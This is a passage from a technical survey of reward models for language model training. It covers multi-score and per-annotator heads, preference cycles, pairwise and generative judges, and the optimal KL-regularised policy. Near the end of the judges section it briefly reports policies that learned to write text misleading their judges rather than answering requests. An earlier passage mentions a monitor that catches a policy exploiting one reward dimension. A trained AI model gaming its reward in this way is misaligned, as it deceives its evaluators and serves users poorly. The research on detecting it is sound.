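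The gate depends only on the prompt, so for any one prompt the formula reduces to a single linear head with weights $\sum_j g_j(x)w_j$. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* points out that such models therefore still cannot represent a cycle. Across prompts, however, a gated model is less limited than a single linear head. It can favor short answers when the prompt is a quick factual question and long answers when the prompt asks for an explanation, even if no single feature in the embedding combines length with prompt type.

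These models need extra annotation, typically a rating for each quality, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. Someone also has to choose the qualities and, if there is no learned gate, the weights. A gate trained on pooled comparisons learns a compromise between annotators with different priorities, which brings back part of the original problem.

Giving several scores doesn't clearly make a reward model more accurate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* collects results averaged over three benchmarks, with ArmoRM at 62.1%, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward at 63.3%, and DeepSeek's single-score Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion parameters at 64.3%. These models differ in backbone and training data as well as in their output heads, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

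#### Adding scores or counting wins

Adding the scores prevents cycles. Makhijani and Ugander propose a model that also gives each item three scores but decides each comparison by majority vote. An item wins if it is ahead on at least two of the three scores after random noise is applied to each. For example, three responses might have scores (1, 3, −1), (−1, 1, 3) and (3, −1, 1). Each set adds up to 3, so a model that adds them predicts a three-way tie. Under the voting rule with logistic noise, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 78% of the time. Doubling all the scores raises this to 96%.

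A model that gives each item three scores can represent cycles of any length in which every win is nearly certain. It can also represent any pattern of win probabilities among three items, but not every pattern among five.

### One score per annotator or group

If the dataset records who made each choice, a model can learn a separate weight vector for each annotator or group on a shared backbone. Annotator $k$'s score is then $r_k(x,y)=w_k\cdot h(x,y)$. Each annotator's scores give a consistent ranking, but the population's predicted choices can form a cycle. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and their heads score first, second and third choices as 2, 0 and −2. Averaging their predicted probabilities gives A a 59% chance of being chosen over B, B the same chance over C, and C the same chance over A.

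Training a separate head for each annotator would take thousands of comparisons per person, and few annotators make that many. A model needs less data if it learns a few shared heads and describes each annotator by how much weight to give each one. With five shared heads, a new annotator adds only five numbers, which can be estimated from a modest number of choices.

A chatbot that serves one person can use that person's head, but a policy for everyone needs a combined score. The average of several linear heads is itself a linear head. It can still differ from a head fitted to the pooled choices, because it reflects how strongly each group prefers one response to another. However, the scale of each head depends on how noisy that annotator's choices are, so a plain average gives careful annotators more influence than careless ones. It also gives each group influence in proportion to its number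 of heads, which developers rarely choose deliberately.

### A distribution of scores

The ordinal model described earlier predicts a probability for each possible rating and assumes that the ratings of two responses are independent draws. It keeps each response separate, yet it can represent some cycles. Makhijani and Ugander give an example with three dice, which work equally well as predicted ratings on a scale from 1 to 9:

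| Response | Equally likely ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

Response A beats B five times in nine, and B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. If the developer ranks the responses by their average rating, the cycle disappears and all three tie.

The strength of these cycles is limited. Makhijani and Ugander cite a 1965 result by Trybula that, with independent draws, the wins in a three-way cycle cannot all have probabilities above 61.8%. The limit is two-thirds for four responses and approaches 75% for very long cycles. Three annotators with rotated rankings of three responses produce a cycle in which each response beats the next two-thirds of the time. This is above the three-way limit, so a distributional head cannot match it. The cycle depends on which annotator liked which response, and independent draws do not preserve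 that information.

A distributional head can also give scores an absolute meaning. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to the comparisons and trains the model to put most of its probability in the matching part of the scale. This changed average accuracy by less than a point, up or down, at all four model sizes. But it lets a developer set a threshold for acceptable responses, which ordinary comparisons give no basis for.

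### Reading both responses together

A *pairwise preference model* takes the prompt and both responses as one text and returns the probability that the first response is better. It doesn't score each response separately, so the architecture doesn't force its preferences into a ranking. Some versions put a classification head on the last token, while others prompt the language model to output "1" or "2" and use the score of one of those tokens.

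One drawback that Zhang and colleagues describe is that the order of the responses affects the prediction, because the model processes text from left to right. Shuffling the order during training reduces the problem, but the predictions remain quite asymmetric. Running the model in both orders and taking half the difference of the two log-odds removes the asymmetry but doubles the compute.

The other drawback is the number of comparisons. With 64 candidate responses, comparing all 2,016 pairs in both orders takes 4,032 passes, while a scalar reward model needs 64. A knockout tournament needs only 63 comparisons, but if the best candidates form a cycle, the winner depends on how the candidates are paired.

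### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues designed the General Preference Model (GPM) to represent cycles with only one pass through the backbone per response. In its smallest form, the head turns each response into a vector of two numbers, $v=(v_1,v_2)$. The score for preferring response $i$ to response $j$ is

$$s(i,j)=v_i^\top R\,v_j=v_{i,2}\,v_{j,1}-v_{i,1}\,v_{j,2},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

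and the logistic function turns this score into a probability. The matrix $R$ is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign. Swapping the two responses therefore reverses the sign of $s$, and the order in which they appear cannot bias the result. A response compared with itself scores 0, a 50% chance.

The model gives every vector a length of 1, so a response is a point on a circle and $s$ is the sine of the angle from $j$ to $i$. Three evenly spaced points form a cycle:

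| Response | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120° | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| B | 0° | (1, 0) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.866) |

- A against B: 0.866 × 1 − (−0.5) × 0 = 0.866
- B against C: 0 × (−0.5) − 1 × (−0.866) = 0.866
- C against A: (−0.866) × (−0.5) − (−0.5) × 0.866 = 0.866

Each win has a probability of $\sigma(0.866)$, or 70%. Zhang and colleagues divide the scores by 0.1 during training, which raises the probability of each win to nearly 100% for the same three vectors.

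If all the responses lie within less than half of the circle, they form an ordinary ranking. If the vectors may have any length, the Bradley-Terry model is also a special case, because the formula gives $r_i-r_j$ when $v=(1,r)$.

Larger versions use $2k$ numbers per response, divided into $k$ pairs. The formula above gives a score $s_l(i,j)$ for each pair of numbers, and a gate uses the prompt $x$ to compute a nonnegative weight $\lambda_l(x)$ for each score. The total score is $\sum_l \lambda_l(x)\,s_l(i,j)$.

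The formula predates GPM. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier model of games and sports, called blade-chest, which gives each player an attack vector and a defence vector. The model combines each player's attack vector with the other's defence vector, then uses the difference between the two results to predict who is likely to win. With one attack number and one defence number per player, this is the two-number formula. GPM adds a language model that computes the vectors, so it can compare responses that nobody has judged.

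#### What the vectors can represent

Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of $2m$ numbers, one vector per response, can exactly reproduce any table of pairwise scores among $m$ responses in which $s(i,j)=-s(j,i)$. The proof uses the vectors as a lookup table. The first half of response $i$'s vector has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and the second half contains half of each of its scores against the other responses. Combining two responses' vectors takes half of their score from each. When $m$ is even, $m$ numbers per response are enough.

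The theorem needs vectors that grow with the number of responses, while the trained models used between two and eight numbers. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* shows what preferences a fixed vector size can miss. The vectors of A, B and C above add up to zero, so the scores of any fourth response against them also add up to zero, and it cannot beat all three. For example, if three flawed answers had these vectors, the model could not prefer a correct answer to all of them. More dimensions help, but for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which no response can beat every member.

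The same paper's remedy is a hybrid that adds an ordinary score:

$$s(i,j)=r_i-r_j+v_i^\top W v_j$$

where $W$ is skew-symmetric. The last term is bounded, so a response with a high enough $r$ beats everything in the cycle. The formula invites a developer to read the first part as the ranking and the second as the cycles, but training doesn't separate them cleanly. The second part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In a trained model with two-number vectors, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), so part of the ranking had leaked into the term meant for cycles.

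#### Results on cycles built for the purpose

Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback's ratings to build four datasets, each with 216 to 363 cyclic cases. GPM predicted 100% of the preferences in all four. The Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. It ranks responses by a single score, and no ranking can get more than two-thirds of the preferences in a three-way cycle right.

The result confirms that training can find the vectors. It is weaker evidence of how the models would perform on new text, because they trained for 50 passes and the test used other pairs from the training dataset.

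The hybrid's test added a fourth response that beat the other three. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, the accuracy a model gets by recognising the best response and guessing among the rest. It then rose towards 100% as the model learned the cycle. The hybrid reached 75% faster than a GPM with four numbers and finished with higher accuracy, while a GPM with two numbers never learned the cycle.

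### Why these models are harder to fit

With a linear head on a frozen backbone, the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is concave, so training cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. Makhijani and Ugander prove that if a model learns a vector for each item and can express a preference cycle, its log-likelihood is not concave.

A short argument shows why. Let $f(u,v)$ be the predicted chance that an item with vector $u$ beats one with vector $v$, and suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability above a half. Averaging the three inputs $(a,b)$, $(b,c)$ and $(c,a)$ gives $(m,m)$, where $m$ is the average of the three vectors. If $\log f$ were concave, then

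$$\log f(m,m)\;\ge\;\tfrac13\bigl[\log f(a,b)+\log f(b,c)+\log f(c,a)\bigr]\;>\;\log\tfrac12$$

But an item facing its exact equal must win half the time, so $f(m,m)=\tfrac12$, which is a contradiction.

Losing concavity may matter little in practice. Makhijani and Ugander fitted each of their models five times, and the solutions were almost equally good. A reward model with a trainable backbone has a non-convex loss anyway.

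The theorem also doesn't apply to frozen backbones, because it assumes that training adjusts the items' vectors. Duan and colleagues' model scores a pair by $a^\top\Sigma\,b$ plus a term for each player's own strength, and it learns the skew-symmetric matrix $\Sigma$ as well as the vectors $a$ and $b$. If a frozen language model supplies the vectors and training adjusts only $\Sigma$, the score is linear in the unknowns, so the fit is again logistic regression with a convex loss. The model can still represent cycles. On Gemma-2B's 2,048 features, $\Sigma$ has about 2.1 million free entries, too many for most datasets. Compressing the embeddings to 50 numbers first would reduce that to 1,225.

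More general models also need more data. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) analyse a toy case in which one score per response correctly describes people's preferences, and people judge every pair of $K$ responses $n$ times. An estimator that treats each pair separately uses only the $n$ judgements of that pair. One that fits scores uses all the comparisons involving each response, and its error bound is smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt K$. With 100 responses and 100 judgements per pair, the bound on the largest error in any win probability, at 95% confidence, is about 0.25 for the first estimator and 0.04 for the second. A neural network shares information between similar pairs, so generality should increase its error by less than this.

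### Training a policy without an absolute score

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response, but GPM only compares responses in pairs. So Zhang and colleagues sample several responses from the current policy and reward each by its average score against them. A response's reward therefore changes as the policy changes. This averaging resembles the Borda averaging implicit in fitting a single score, with the policy's responses as the candidates.

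If A, B and C form an even cycle, all three average zero, so the policy gains nothing by favoring any of them. This is sensible because no single response beats both of the others, and a policy that gives each one a third of the time doesn't lose on average to any other policy.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, keep GPM's pairs of numbers separate for longer. Their method works as follows:

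1. The policy, which starts as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. A frozen GPM with three pairs of numbers compares every response with the other seven, once for each pair of numbers, and averages the results.
3. The method rescales each of the three averages to the same spread across the group, so that none dominates because its raw scores are larger.
4. It adds them up with GPM's weights for that prompt and makes responses with high totals more likely.

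During training, a monitor tracks how much of the variation comes from each pair of numbers. If one pair comes to account for most of it, the policy may be exploiting a flaw in that pair, so the monitor lowers the pair's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo judges a policy's answers against its own, this policy won 56.5% of comparisons after a correction for length. A policy trained with a Bradley-Terry model of the same size won 41.9%. Representing cycles probably contributes little to this gain, because a single pair of numbers can already represent the cycle in the table above, and the version with one pair won only 44.2%. Two pairs gave 51.9%, three gave 56.5% and six gave 55.7%. Rescaling all the scores together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about four points, and switching off the monitor lowered it by 3.7.

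Those components would work with any reward model that gives several scores. Umer and colleagues' baselines don't include a multi-objective model with each score rescaled separately, which would be the natural comparison. Their results also come from one starting policy and one set of preference data.

### Gains on ordinary comparisons

Most preference benchmarks consist of isolated pairs, which cannot form a cycle. If GPM does better on them, the gain would have to come from something other than its ability to represent cycles, such as easier training or a more flexible treatment of different prompts.

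Zhang and colleagues reported a clear gain on RewardBench in 2025. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* repeated the comparison on RewardBench 2, a newer test that mostly asks a model to pick the best of four responses. Both papers used the same two backbones and versions of the same collection of about 80,000 comparisons. The averages, in percent, were:

| Model | RewardBench, Gemma-2B | RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B |
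|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 74.9 | 90.6 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| GPM, 2 numbers | 80.3 | 91.4 | 55.3 | 70.1 |
| GPM, 4 numbers | 80.4 | 91.6 | 56.4 | 69.7 |

GPM's lead of more than five points on the smaller backbone shrinks to half a point or less on the newer test. On the larger backbone, GPM has no lead. The division by 0.1 may explain the earlier result, because it makes GPM's scores ten times as large in the loss and so changes how fast GPM learns. The Bradley-Terry loss had no such factor, and tuning its learning rate separately might have closed some of the gap.

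The hybrid did a little better, with 57.6% and 71.0% on RewardBench 2. The paper highlights its result on questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 74.5% on the larger backbone, against 73.5% for both rivals. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 102 questions, in which case the lead would be one question. Removing parts of the design also changed the average score by up to about a point, and on the larger backbone one version with parts removed scored higher than every complete one. Differences this small may come from variation between training runs.

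Pairwise preference models have a mixed record too. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, DeepSeek's pairwise model scored 87.1% on RewardBench, while its Bradley-Terry model of the same size scored 81.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the pairwise model averaged 62.9% and the Bradley-Terry model 64.3%. The paper reports averages with and without RewardBench because some of that benchmark's test material is known to have ended up in training data.

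However, average accuracy can hide a real cycle. Duan and colleagues give a toy tournament with eight match-ups, in which a model that allows only rankings gets two wrong. Its accuracy is only two points lower because those players rarely meet. Rare comparisons could still matter for a reward model if a policy later learns to write the kinds of responses they involve.

Data with many comparisons per pair show cycles more directly. When Makhijani and Ugander's three-score model was fitted to the Street Fighter results, its predictions mostly matched those of a model that gives each character one score. In the strongest cycle it found, the weakest win had a probability of 59%, and this dataset had by far the most cycles. For a developer with ordinary preference data, disagreement between groups is therefore a better reason to add scores than cycles are, and the first step is recording who made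 each choice. A hybrid or GPM head is worth testing once repeated judgements on three or more responses to the same prompt show cycles that noise cannot explain.

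## Reward models that write a judgement

A *generative reward model*, often called a *judge*, is a language model that judges responses by writing text. It keeps its original output layer and can discuss a response's strengths and flaws before giving a verdict. It can learn from the same pairwise choices as a scalar reward model, but developers have to turn its words into numbers to use as rewards.

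### From a prompt to a number

The prompt usually contains instructions, the user's request and two responses labelled A and B. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) has the model judge which response better fulfils the request and answer A or B in a fixed format that software can read. An *answer-only* judge writes this verdict immediately, while a *reasoning* judge writes an analysis first. Other prompts contain a single response to grade or a list of responses to rank.

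The simplest number to take from a verdict is the probability that the model gives to the token "A". *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses the logarithm of this probability as the reward. For an answer-only judge, the calculation is close to that of a linear head. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the output layer's weight vectors for the tokens "A" and "B", and $h$ is the embedding at the last position, then counting only these two tokens gives

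$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{u_A\cdot h}}{e^{u_A\cdot h}+e^{u_B\cdot h}}=\sigma\bigl((u_A-u_B)\cdot h\bigr)$$

The judge therefore works like a linear head with weights $u_A-u_B$ on a joint embedding of both responses. Unlike the random initial weights of a new head, these weights come from pretraining, where the model learned when to write each letter.

Written grades are coarse. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) gives the example of two proof steps worth 3.6 and 4.4, which would both get a 4. Asking for decimals is an awkward fix because "3.8" takes several tokens and the model's confidence is spread over all of them. A better method is to average the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. If a model assigns a probability of 20% to a 7, 50% to an 8 and 30% to a 9, the score is 8.1.

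Reasoning makes these probabilities less useful, because the analysis usually determines the verdict before the model writes it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a grading model that reasons before it grades, and measured the probability it gave to a positive grade, in *RRC*. The probability was below 0.1 in 42% of cases and above 0.9 in 46%, so it does little to distinguish two good responses. Sampling several analyses and averaging the verdicts gives a finer score but takes several times the computation.

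### Training on the same choices

Training an answer-only judge lowers $-\log P$ for the letter of the response people chose. By the formula above, this is the Bradley-Terry loss with $(u_A-u_B)\cdot h$ in place of the score gap, apart from the small probability the model gives to other tokens.

A reasoning judge is harder to train because most preference datasets contain no analyses to imitate. The common solution is reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge writes several analyses of the same pair, and each gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human choice and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight verdicts are right, each right one counts for +0.58 and each wrong one for −1.73. Training then makes the judge more likely to write analyses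 like the successful ones. In Raychev and colleagues' test with a four-billion-parameter (4B) judge, GRPO raised accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating the analyses of a 32B model raised it only to 64.7%.

With only two possible verdicts, however, a poor analysis often reaches the right one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with critiques written by people. Among correct verdicts, 26% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a flawed critique, as did 44% of those from a 7B generative reward model. A language model made the comparisons, so these rates are approximate, but they are high enough that a developer shouldn't treat a critique as the reason for the verdict. The team then gave judges an extra reward for making the same main points as a human critic. Across seven benchmarks, this raised a 7B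 judge's average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the second average, but its seven results average 63.4%.)

Pairwise choices can also train a judge that grades one response at a time, without anyone supplying correct grades. In *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes several critiques and grades for the chosen response and several for the rejected one. The reward for each grade of the chosen response is the average of $\sigma(s_c-s_r)$, where $s_c$ is that grade and $s_r$ runs over the rejected response's grades. If the chosen response gets an 8 and a 6 and the rejected one gets a 5 and a 7, the reward is 0.84 for the 8 and 0.50 for the 6, so the judge learns to give the chosen response higher grades.

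### What the writing adds

A judge can use more computation on a response by writing more, which a scalar reward model cannot do. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained 8B judges to reason at three lengths. They measured the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the larger model that had graded the training data, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

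| Average length of the reasoning (tokens) | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 43 | 79.9 |
| 200 | 86.0 |
| 982 | 89.3 |

Longer reasoning clearly helped, but a 14B judge that gave its grade immediately reached 87.8, so a larger backbone can replace much of the reasoning.

A judge's prompt can also state criteria for the particular request, so a developer can change what counts as a good answer without retraining. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt. The rubrics raised the agreement of a 14B answer-only judge that had no preference training from 41.7 to 60.9. After the judge had trained on about 164,000 graded examples, rubrics raised its agreement only from 87.8 to 89.7, which suggests that written criteria help most when labels are scarce.

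### Accuracy at different sizes

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested published scalar and generative reward models, along with their own RM-NLHF, on the same seven benchmarks:

| Reward models | Type | Smaller model (%) | Larger model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B and INF-ORM 70B | Scalar | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| RM-R1, 7B and 32B | Generative | 57.6 | 70.4 |
| RRM, 7B and 32B | Generative | 58.9 | 70.1 |
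| RM-NLHF, 7B and 32B | Generative | 63.4 | 73.0 |

Scalar models score much higher at 7B to 8B, but generative models gain far more from a larger backbone. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that generative models scale better. The table is only weak evidence for this, because the two scalar models come from different developers with different training data, and the generative models use a different backbone family. Much of the generative models' gain was also present before preference training. When prompted as a judge, the 7B Qwen backbone averaged 52.1% and the 32B one 66.7%.

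DeepSeek's 27B Bradley-Terry model can be compared more closely with a generative model of the same size, since both trained on about 237,000 examples. In results that Song and colleagues collected, the generative model scored higher on RewardBench (86.0% to 81.7%), but the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on 10,200 human votes from Chatbot Arena (68.3% to 64.7%) and on pairs where one answer was verifiably correct (66.7% to 59.8%). J1, a newer 32B reasoning judge, reached 76.8% on the verifiable pairs but only 66.8% on the human votes, below the Bradley-Terry model. Reasoning may help more with finding errors than with predicting which answer people will like.

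### Judges from 0.6B to 14B in policy training

A judge that is accurate on a fixed set of responses may still be a poor source of rewards. Raychev and colleagues tested this with short stories. They first trained a 32B answer-only judge on 21,000 pairs of stories, using Reddit votes to decide which story in each pair was better. This *gold judge* agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then stood in for human readers by labelling about 21,800 more pairs, which the team used to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the answer-only judges with supervised learning and the reasoning judges with GRPO.

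The team then used each judge to train a policy with online direct preference optimization. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and training made the policy more likely to write the winning story. The gold judge periodically compared the policies' stories, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

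On the fixed pairs, reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. Yet answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. With a 4B policy, the leads at each policy's best point were:

| Size of the judge | Lead of the policy trained with the answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
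| 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |

The 4B policy improved more with larger answer-only judges, even when the judge was larger than the policy. It peaked at 1488 with the 4B judge, 1549 with the 8B judge and 1719 with the 14B judge. With reasoning judges, it peaked slightly higher with the 8B judge (1507) than with the 14B judge (1451). That 56-point lead corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. Each setting had only one training run, and the intervals don't cover variation between runs, so a second run could reverse the order of the two reasoning judges.

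Accuracy poorly predicted policy quality even among versions of the same judge. A checkpoint of a 4B reasoning judge from partway through training, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

The Elo results depend heavily on the gold judge, which was itself an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family. A different and much larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the one from the answer-only side 42 times, close to an even split. High ratings also didn't guarantee varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy shared the same opening line.

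Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on general requests and found the opposite. Policies trained with answer-only judges earned nearly the maximum reward from those judges while their grades from the gold judge fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly with both their training judges and the gold judge. However, these policies had learned to write text that misleads judges instead of answering the request. One, built on Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark.

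The two experiments' results conflict less than they seem to. In both, the winning judges had the same format as the gold judge, which was answer-only in the first experiment and a reasoning model in the second. The second team's successful reasoning judges had also been trained to imitate the gold judge's analyses. When the team used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues had, the reasoning judges trained poor policies too. Neither team had people rate the final policies, so it remains unclear which kind of judge leads to answers that people prefer.

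### Order effects, inconsistent rankings and cost

Judges that read two responses together can favour whichever comes first or second, as can pairwise models that write no judgement. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ReflectRM* by counting a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the right response in both orders. On human preference votes, Qwen3-4B was right 60.1% of the time in the usual test, but on a sample of 1,000 pairs it was right in both orders only 34.9% of the time. Their method trains a judge to compare analyses as well as responses, which raised the two figures to 64.2% and 51.7%. The judge writes eight analyses of each pair and then makes seven comparisons between them. A simpler precaution is to ask for a verdict in both orders and discard pairs with conflicting verdicts, as Raychev and colleagues did.

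Verdicts on several responses can also form cycles, with A judged better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Asking for a full ranking doesn't ensure stable results. *RMGAP* (2026) found that an 8B scalar model matched a 235B judge's pairwise accuracy but ranked responses far more consistently (58% versus 16%).

The compute needed for judging adds up quickly in policy training. With eight responses to a prompt, a judge that grades each one makes eight judgements, while a judge that compares every pair makes 28. Liu and colleagues found that training took roughly six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a grading judge. Even grading judges needed 32 GPUs when they reasoned, as many as training the policy itself.

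### Turning rankings into rewards

The usual way to get a reward from a pairwise judge is to compare each response with one reference answer and use the probability of winning. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that this wastes the judge's main strength, which is ranking, because after reasoning the probabilities say little about how large a difference is. Their *ranking-based reward construction* discards the probabilities and counts wins:

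1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. The judge compares every pair. It can judge each pair several times, with the majority deciding the winner.
3. If the verdicts form a cycle, an algorithm looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes.
4. Each response earns 0.1 for every response ranked below it.

Suppose the judge compares three responses, A, B and C, and votes eight times on each pair. A beats B by 7 to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. Each response wins one pair, so counting wins gives a tie. The ranking A, B, C contradicts eight votes, fewer than any other ranking, so A, B and C get rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

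A second version compares each response with a fixed set of *anchors*, which are answers that a reference policy wrote in advance, and counts wins against those. The team tested both versions with 8B reward models and a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark:

| Source of the reward | Win rate (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 8.2 |
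| Judge's probability of a win over one reference | 35.8 | 10.5 |
| Wins against the other responses | 38.7 | 13.2 |
| Wins against the other responses, eight votes each | 40.0 | 15.2 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 10.6 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.8 |

Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain. With 3B reward models and as many judgements as the ranking method, the probability method reached at most 32.8%, while counting wins reached 36.4%.

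The judge's advantage over the scalar model is less certain. Both were trained on the same 40,500 preferences, but only the judge's training data included the annotators' written explanations. The team also didn't try converting the scalar model's scores into ranks, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from ranking and how much from the judge.

With eight responses, anchors save comparisons only if there are three or fewer of them. Eight anchors require 64 comparisons, while comparing every pair requires 28, so the paper's general claim that anchors save comparisons needs correcting. If the verdicts from comparing every pair contain no cycles, the eight responses always have 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, whether they are nearly identical or very different. These win counts therefore don't reflect how much better one response is than another, contrary to what the paper says.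 Anchors can preserve some information about the size of the difference, because two similar responses may beat the same number of anchors.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits Bradley-Terry scores to a judge's verdicts, so the gaps between candidates' scores can differ in size. Its schedule for choosing pairs reduces the number of comparisons for eight candidates from 28 to 20.

### When a scalar head is still the better choice

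A scalar head is better when a system has to score many responses. For 64 candidates, a judge that writes 982 tokens about each would generate nearly 63,000 tokens, even without comparing pairs, while a scalar head generates none. A scalar head is also the better default when the backbone has around 8B parameters and the training data consists of tens of thousands of human choices, particularly if the goal is to predict what people like. Its scores are consistent for any set of candidates and can express small differences that a written grade would round away.

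A judge makes more sense when the backbone has 32B parameters or more, when there are few labels, when the criteria change from prompt to prompt, or when careful checking can expose an error. Judges might also be more accurate on unfamiliar text. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found this for *value models*, which predict how well a partly written answer will turn out. The generative version had only modestly lower error than the scalar version on familiar mathematics problems, but less than half the error on harder competition problems. Nobody has yet shown the same for reward models trained on human preferences.

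Developers who want a reward model that can follow written criteria without much extra computation can start with an answer-only judge, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. It uses the pretrained output layer, and its verdict takes only about as much computation as reading the two responses.

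## What the trained language model inherits

The policy learns only from the reward model's scores, whether the model has a scalar head or writes judgements. For any set of scores, training with a KL penalty has one optimal policy, and its formula shows which properties of the reward model the policy inherits.

### The best policy for a given set of scores

For a single prompt, the policy chooses a probability $\pi(y)$ for each response to maximise

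$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

with the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. It adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

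Solving for $\pi(y)$ and putting the prompt back into the notation gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all responses. The best policy is thus the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that this solution is unique and leaves some probability on every response the reference model can give. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response. Raheja and Pochhi describe this as *preference collapse*, because answers that only a minority prefers disappear completely.

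Same-prompt comparisons leave an arbitrary offset $C(x)$ in the scores for each prompt. This offset doesn't change the policy, because adding it to every score for a prompt multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $e^{C(x)/\beta}$.

The scale of the scores matters only relative to $\beta$. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the earlier example, two responses had true scores 2 apart, but a reward model fitted to careless annotators' choices put them only 0.5 apart. With $\beta=1$, the true gap would multiply the odds of the better response by 7.4, while the fitted gap multiplies them by only 1.6. Dividing $\beta$ by four restores the factor of 7.4. If annotators were careful about arithmetic but careless about jokes, no single value of $\beta$ can correct the scores for both, and training will change the policy's arithmetic more than its humour.

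Responses with equal scores keep the proportions they had in the reference model. With $\beta=1$, three responses might work out as follows:

| Response | Reference probability | Score | Numerator | Best policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.08 |

The ratio of A to B is still 5 to 3. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 nearly eliminates C but leaves that ratio unchanged, with A at 62.5% and B at 37.5%. If people greatly prefer B to A because of a detail that the embedding omits, the policy will still produce A more often, however hard the developer optimises. Best-of-n sampling has the same limit when it breaks ties at random. An even preference cycle also leads to equal scores, so the policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the responses in the cycle.

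### How optimisation amplifies errors

When the reward model gives weight to a feature it should ignore, the exponential makes a small error large. In the earlier example, a linear head kept a random starting weight of 0.3 on whether a response was in Spanish, because no training pair had tested that feature. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of Spanish by $e^{3}$, or about 20. If the reference model answered 1% of English prompts in Spanish, and the answers were otherwise equally good, the policy would do so 17% of the time.

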